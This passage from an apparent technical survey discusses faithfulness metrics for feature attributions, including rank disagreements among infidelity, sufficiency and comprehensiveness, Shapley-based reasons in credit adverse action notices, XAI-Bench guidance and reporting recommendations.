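Two metrics are rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model and input, they rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency are rank-non-equivalent by adding a third attribution to their four-feature example from the section on infidelity, where the full output is 20. Infidelity removes one feature at a time, while comprehensiveness removes the two top-ranked features and sufficiency keeps only those two.

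| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution scores best on one metric. The first attribution's two top-ranked features preserve only 1 of the 20 points by themselves, while the second and third features preserve 7. Adding a feature never lowers the model's output, so the model is not especially strange.

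The definition requires only one such example, so meeting it doesn't show how often the metrics disagree on trained models. Two settings of a single metric can also meet it, as with infidelity on $f$, so you can't tell what someone measured from the metric's name alone.

### One incomplete requirement or several different ones

Shanklin and colleagues consider three explanations for disagreements between metrics. Researchers might have different ideas of what faithfulness is. They might share one idea but fill in its details differently. Or they might agree on exactly what to measure but use methods that make different errors.

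They favour the second explanation. The eight metrics define different quantities, so better measurement wouldn't make them agree. They do seem to share an idea, since all of them judge an explanation against the model's outputs. More generally, we can check whether a claim is accurate only if we know what the claim is, and an attribution doesn't come with one. We could read $(3, 2, 2, 1)$ as a prediction of how the output will change, as a ranking, or as a way of selecting the two most important features. Until we know the intended use, and therefore which reading applies, the requirement to be faithful is incomplete.

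The results for A, B and C favor this explanation over measurement error, because the metrics disagree even when their scores are computed exactly. The reliability tests show that measurement error adds to the disagreement in practice, and Shanklin and colleagues accept that all three explanations can be true at once.

The case against rival ideas of faithfulness is weaker. The scheme admits only metrics that use a fixed model's outputs, so we should expect them to share that standard. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation would reject all eight metrics. ROAR, which scores newly trained models, may also reflect a different idea of faithfulness. The argument is convincing for the metrics it covers, but it doesn't show that everyone who uses the word "faithfulness" means the same thing.

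### Reasons for refusing credit

If the intended use has to complete the requirement, a real example should show how far it can. Shanklin and colleagues examine US adverse action notices, in which a lender must state its principal reasons for refusing credit. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of this rule, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender needn't explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. There is no fixed number of reasons, but according to the interpretation, more than four are unlikely to help. The CFPB withdrew separate guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but lenders must still give accurate reasons.

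In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo (2022) propose a way to choose the reasons a lender gives for declining an applicant. Their method groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve. It then uses baseline Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted log-odds of default among the factors. The lender's notice to the applicant names the factors with the largest shares. The bank later applied for a patent on the method.

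Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to choosing the notice that scores highest on a version of faithfulness correlation. This version replaces random groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values, using the Shapley kernel to weight the groups. The score is the correlation between the fall in log-odds and the share of the notice's factors that were replaced. Among notices of the same length, it gives the same ranking as the average Shapley value of the factors named. The reference values and the weighting of the groups are then the choices that need justifying.

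They argue that the reference should be an applicant who only just qualifies. A notice explains why the lender refused instead of approving, and this comparison shows the applicant where the application fell short. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor. The official interpretation only partly supports using an applicant who just qualifies. It gives two example methods, both of which the CFPB accepts. One compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average of all applicants.

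How to treat interactions is still an open question. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Each interacting factor gets a Shapley value of 2, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

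Scoring each factor by the effect of changing it alone would fix this case but fail in others. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both get zero. This is how A treats $x_2$ and $x_3$. In the credit example, the same method assigns 13.5 points in total, although the difference to explain is only 9.5. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who uses Shapley values must justify ranking reasons by their shares of a joint effect.

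They leave the assessment and aggregation rules for future work, but the form of the notice suggests which metrics are suitable. The notice lists factors without amounts, so the order of the attributions matters more than their size, and infidelity would penalise errors that the applicant never sees. The notice also has to describe the model that made the decision, so ROAR is unsuitable.

How to group the features is another open choice. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a lender can't tell from a Shapley value for a group called "revolving credit" whether to name a high balance, a low limit or high use of the limit. A group's value also generally isn't the sum of its features' values. Suppose a penalty of 6 applies only when three features are all bad. Each feature gets 2, but if we group the first two, the group gets 3 instead of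 4. The values sum to 6 either way, but according to the paper, a correct sum is no evidence that the reference or the grouping is appropriate.

### The guide in XAI-Bench

In XAI-Bench, Liu and colleagues give more practical advice, choosing metrics mainly by the data, the model and the available computing power. They recommend faithfulness correlation for questions about single features, monotonicity for cumulative effects, infidelity for models with strong interactions, and Shapley correlation for comparing Shapley estimators when there are few features. They recommend ROAR for models, such as image classifiers, that are unreliable on off-distribution inputs, if there is enough computing power to retrain them.

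This is a useful first filter, but it can lead people to a metric that measures something other than what they wanted to know, without their noticing. For example, it would direct someone who wants to explain a particular image classifier and worries about off-distribution inputs to ROAR, which evaluates newly trained classifiers. ROAD has its own weaknesses, but it would at least keep the original classifier.

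Liu and colleagues advise developers of new explainers to run all the metrics at several levels of feature correlation, then test the explainer in human trials with real data. Running every metric is a good way to find weaknesses, but averaging the ranks would be a mistake because the metrics measure different things. Liu and colleagues call human trials the only foolproof way to evaluate explainers, but such trials measure whether an explanation helps people, which Jacovi and Goldberg argue is no evidence of faithfulness.

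### Choosing by purpose

An auditor of a single model should test the original model and remove features with a baseline or the interventional expectation, because the conditional expectation can't distinguish $f$ from $g$. Faithfulness correlation or infidelity, computed with feature groups of several sizes, is a reasonable choice. If the ranking of explainers changes with group size, the model probably has interactions that one number per feature can't describe. A more direct way to find out whether the model uses a protected characteristic is to change that feature on many inputs and see whether the output ever changes. Some of these inputs will be off-distribution, so the auditor should also check whether the effect appears on realistic ones.

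**Finding informative features in data.** Here the model is only a means of learning about the data, so ROAR's retraining becomes an advantage and the conditional expectation is appropriate. Subhash and colleagues suggest that a scientist looking for discoveries may prefer a list with some irrelevant features to one that misses a relevant feature, since domain knowledge can remove the irrelevant ones. That favours methods that give credit to every copy of redundant information. For someone who wants the shortest useful list, a better test is to train a model on only the top-ranked features and check its accuracy on new data.

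Shapley correlation is the obvious metric for checking a Shapley approximation, provided that the explainer and the exact values use the same reference and the same way of removing features. The mean squared error should accompany it, because a correlation doesn't detect values that are all too large or too small. With many features, exact values are usually available only for special models such as linear ones, and good results on these may not carry over to other models.

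Infidelity without rescaling is the best metric for predicting how a model responds to changed inputs, if the perturbations resemble the changes people will make. For $f$, A is better for someone who can change only one feature, and B is better for someone who may change any combination. If the changes are tiny, the gradient is enough. For one specific change, running the model on the new input is better than any attribution. Attributions are useful when there are too many possible changes to test them all, or when the person who needs the answer has no access to the model.

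### What to report with a score

Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing the choices behind an evaluation together with the reasons for them. For the metrics here, that means reporting:

- the formula and whether higher or lower is better, because names such as monotonicity and ROAR cover several definitions;
- what replaces a removed feature, and how far the altered inputs are from the training data;
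- which features are removed together, and how many samples the score uses;
- how the metric treats signs and whether it rescales the attributions;
- whether the score comes from the original model, a fine-tuned copy or retrained models;
- the score of random attributions and, where it can be calculated, the best possible score;
- how much the score varies between inputs and, with retraining, between training runs.

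Knowing the best possible score matters most for infidelity, because zero may be unattainable when features interact. Subhash and colleagues stress that the choice of baseline strongly affects faithfulness metrics, so a comparison of explainers should also include the ranking under at least one other reasonable baseline. If the order changes, the report should give both rankings and explain which baseline suits the purpose.
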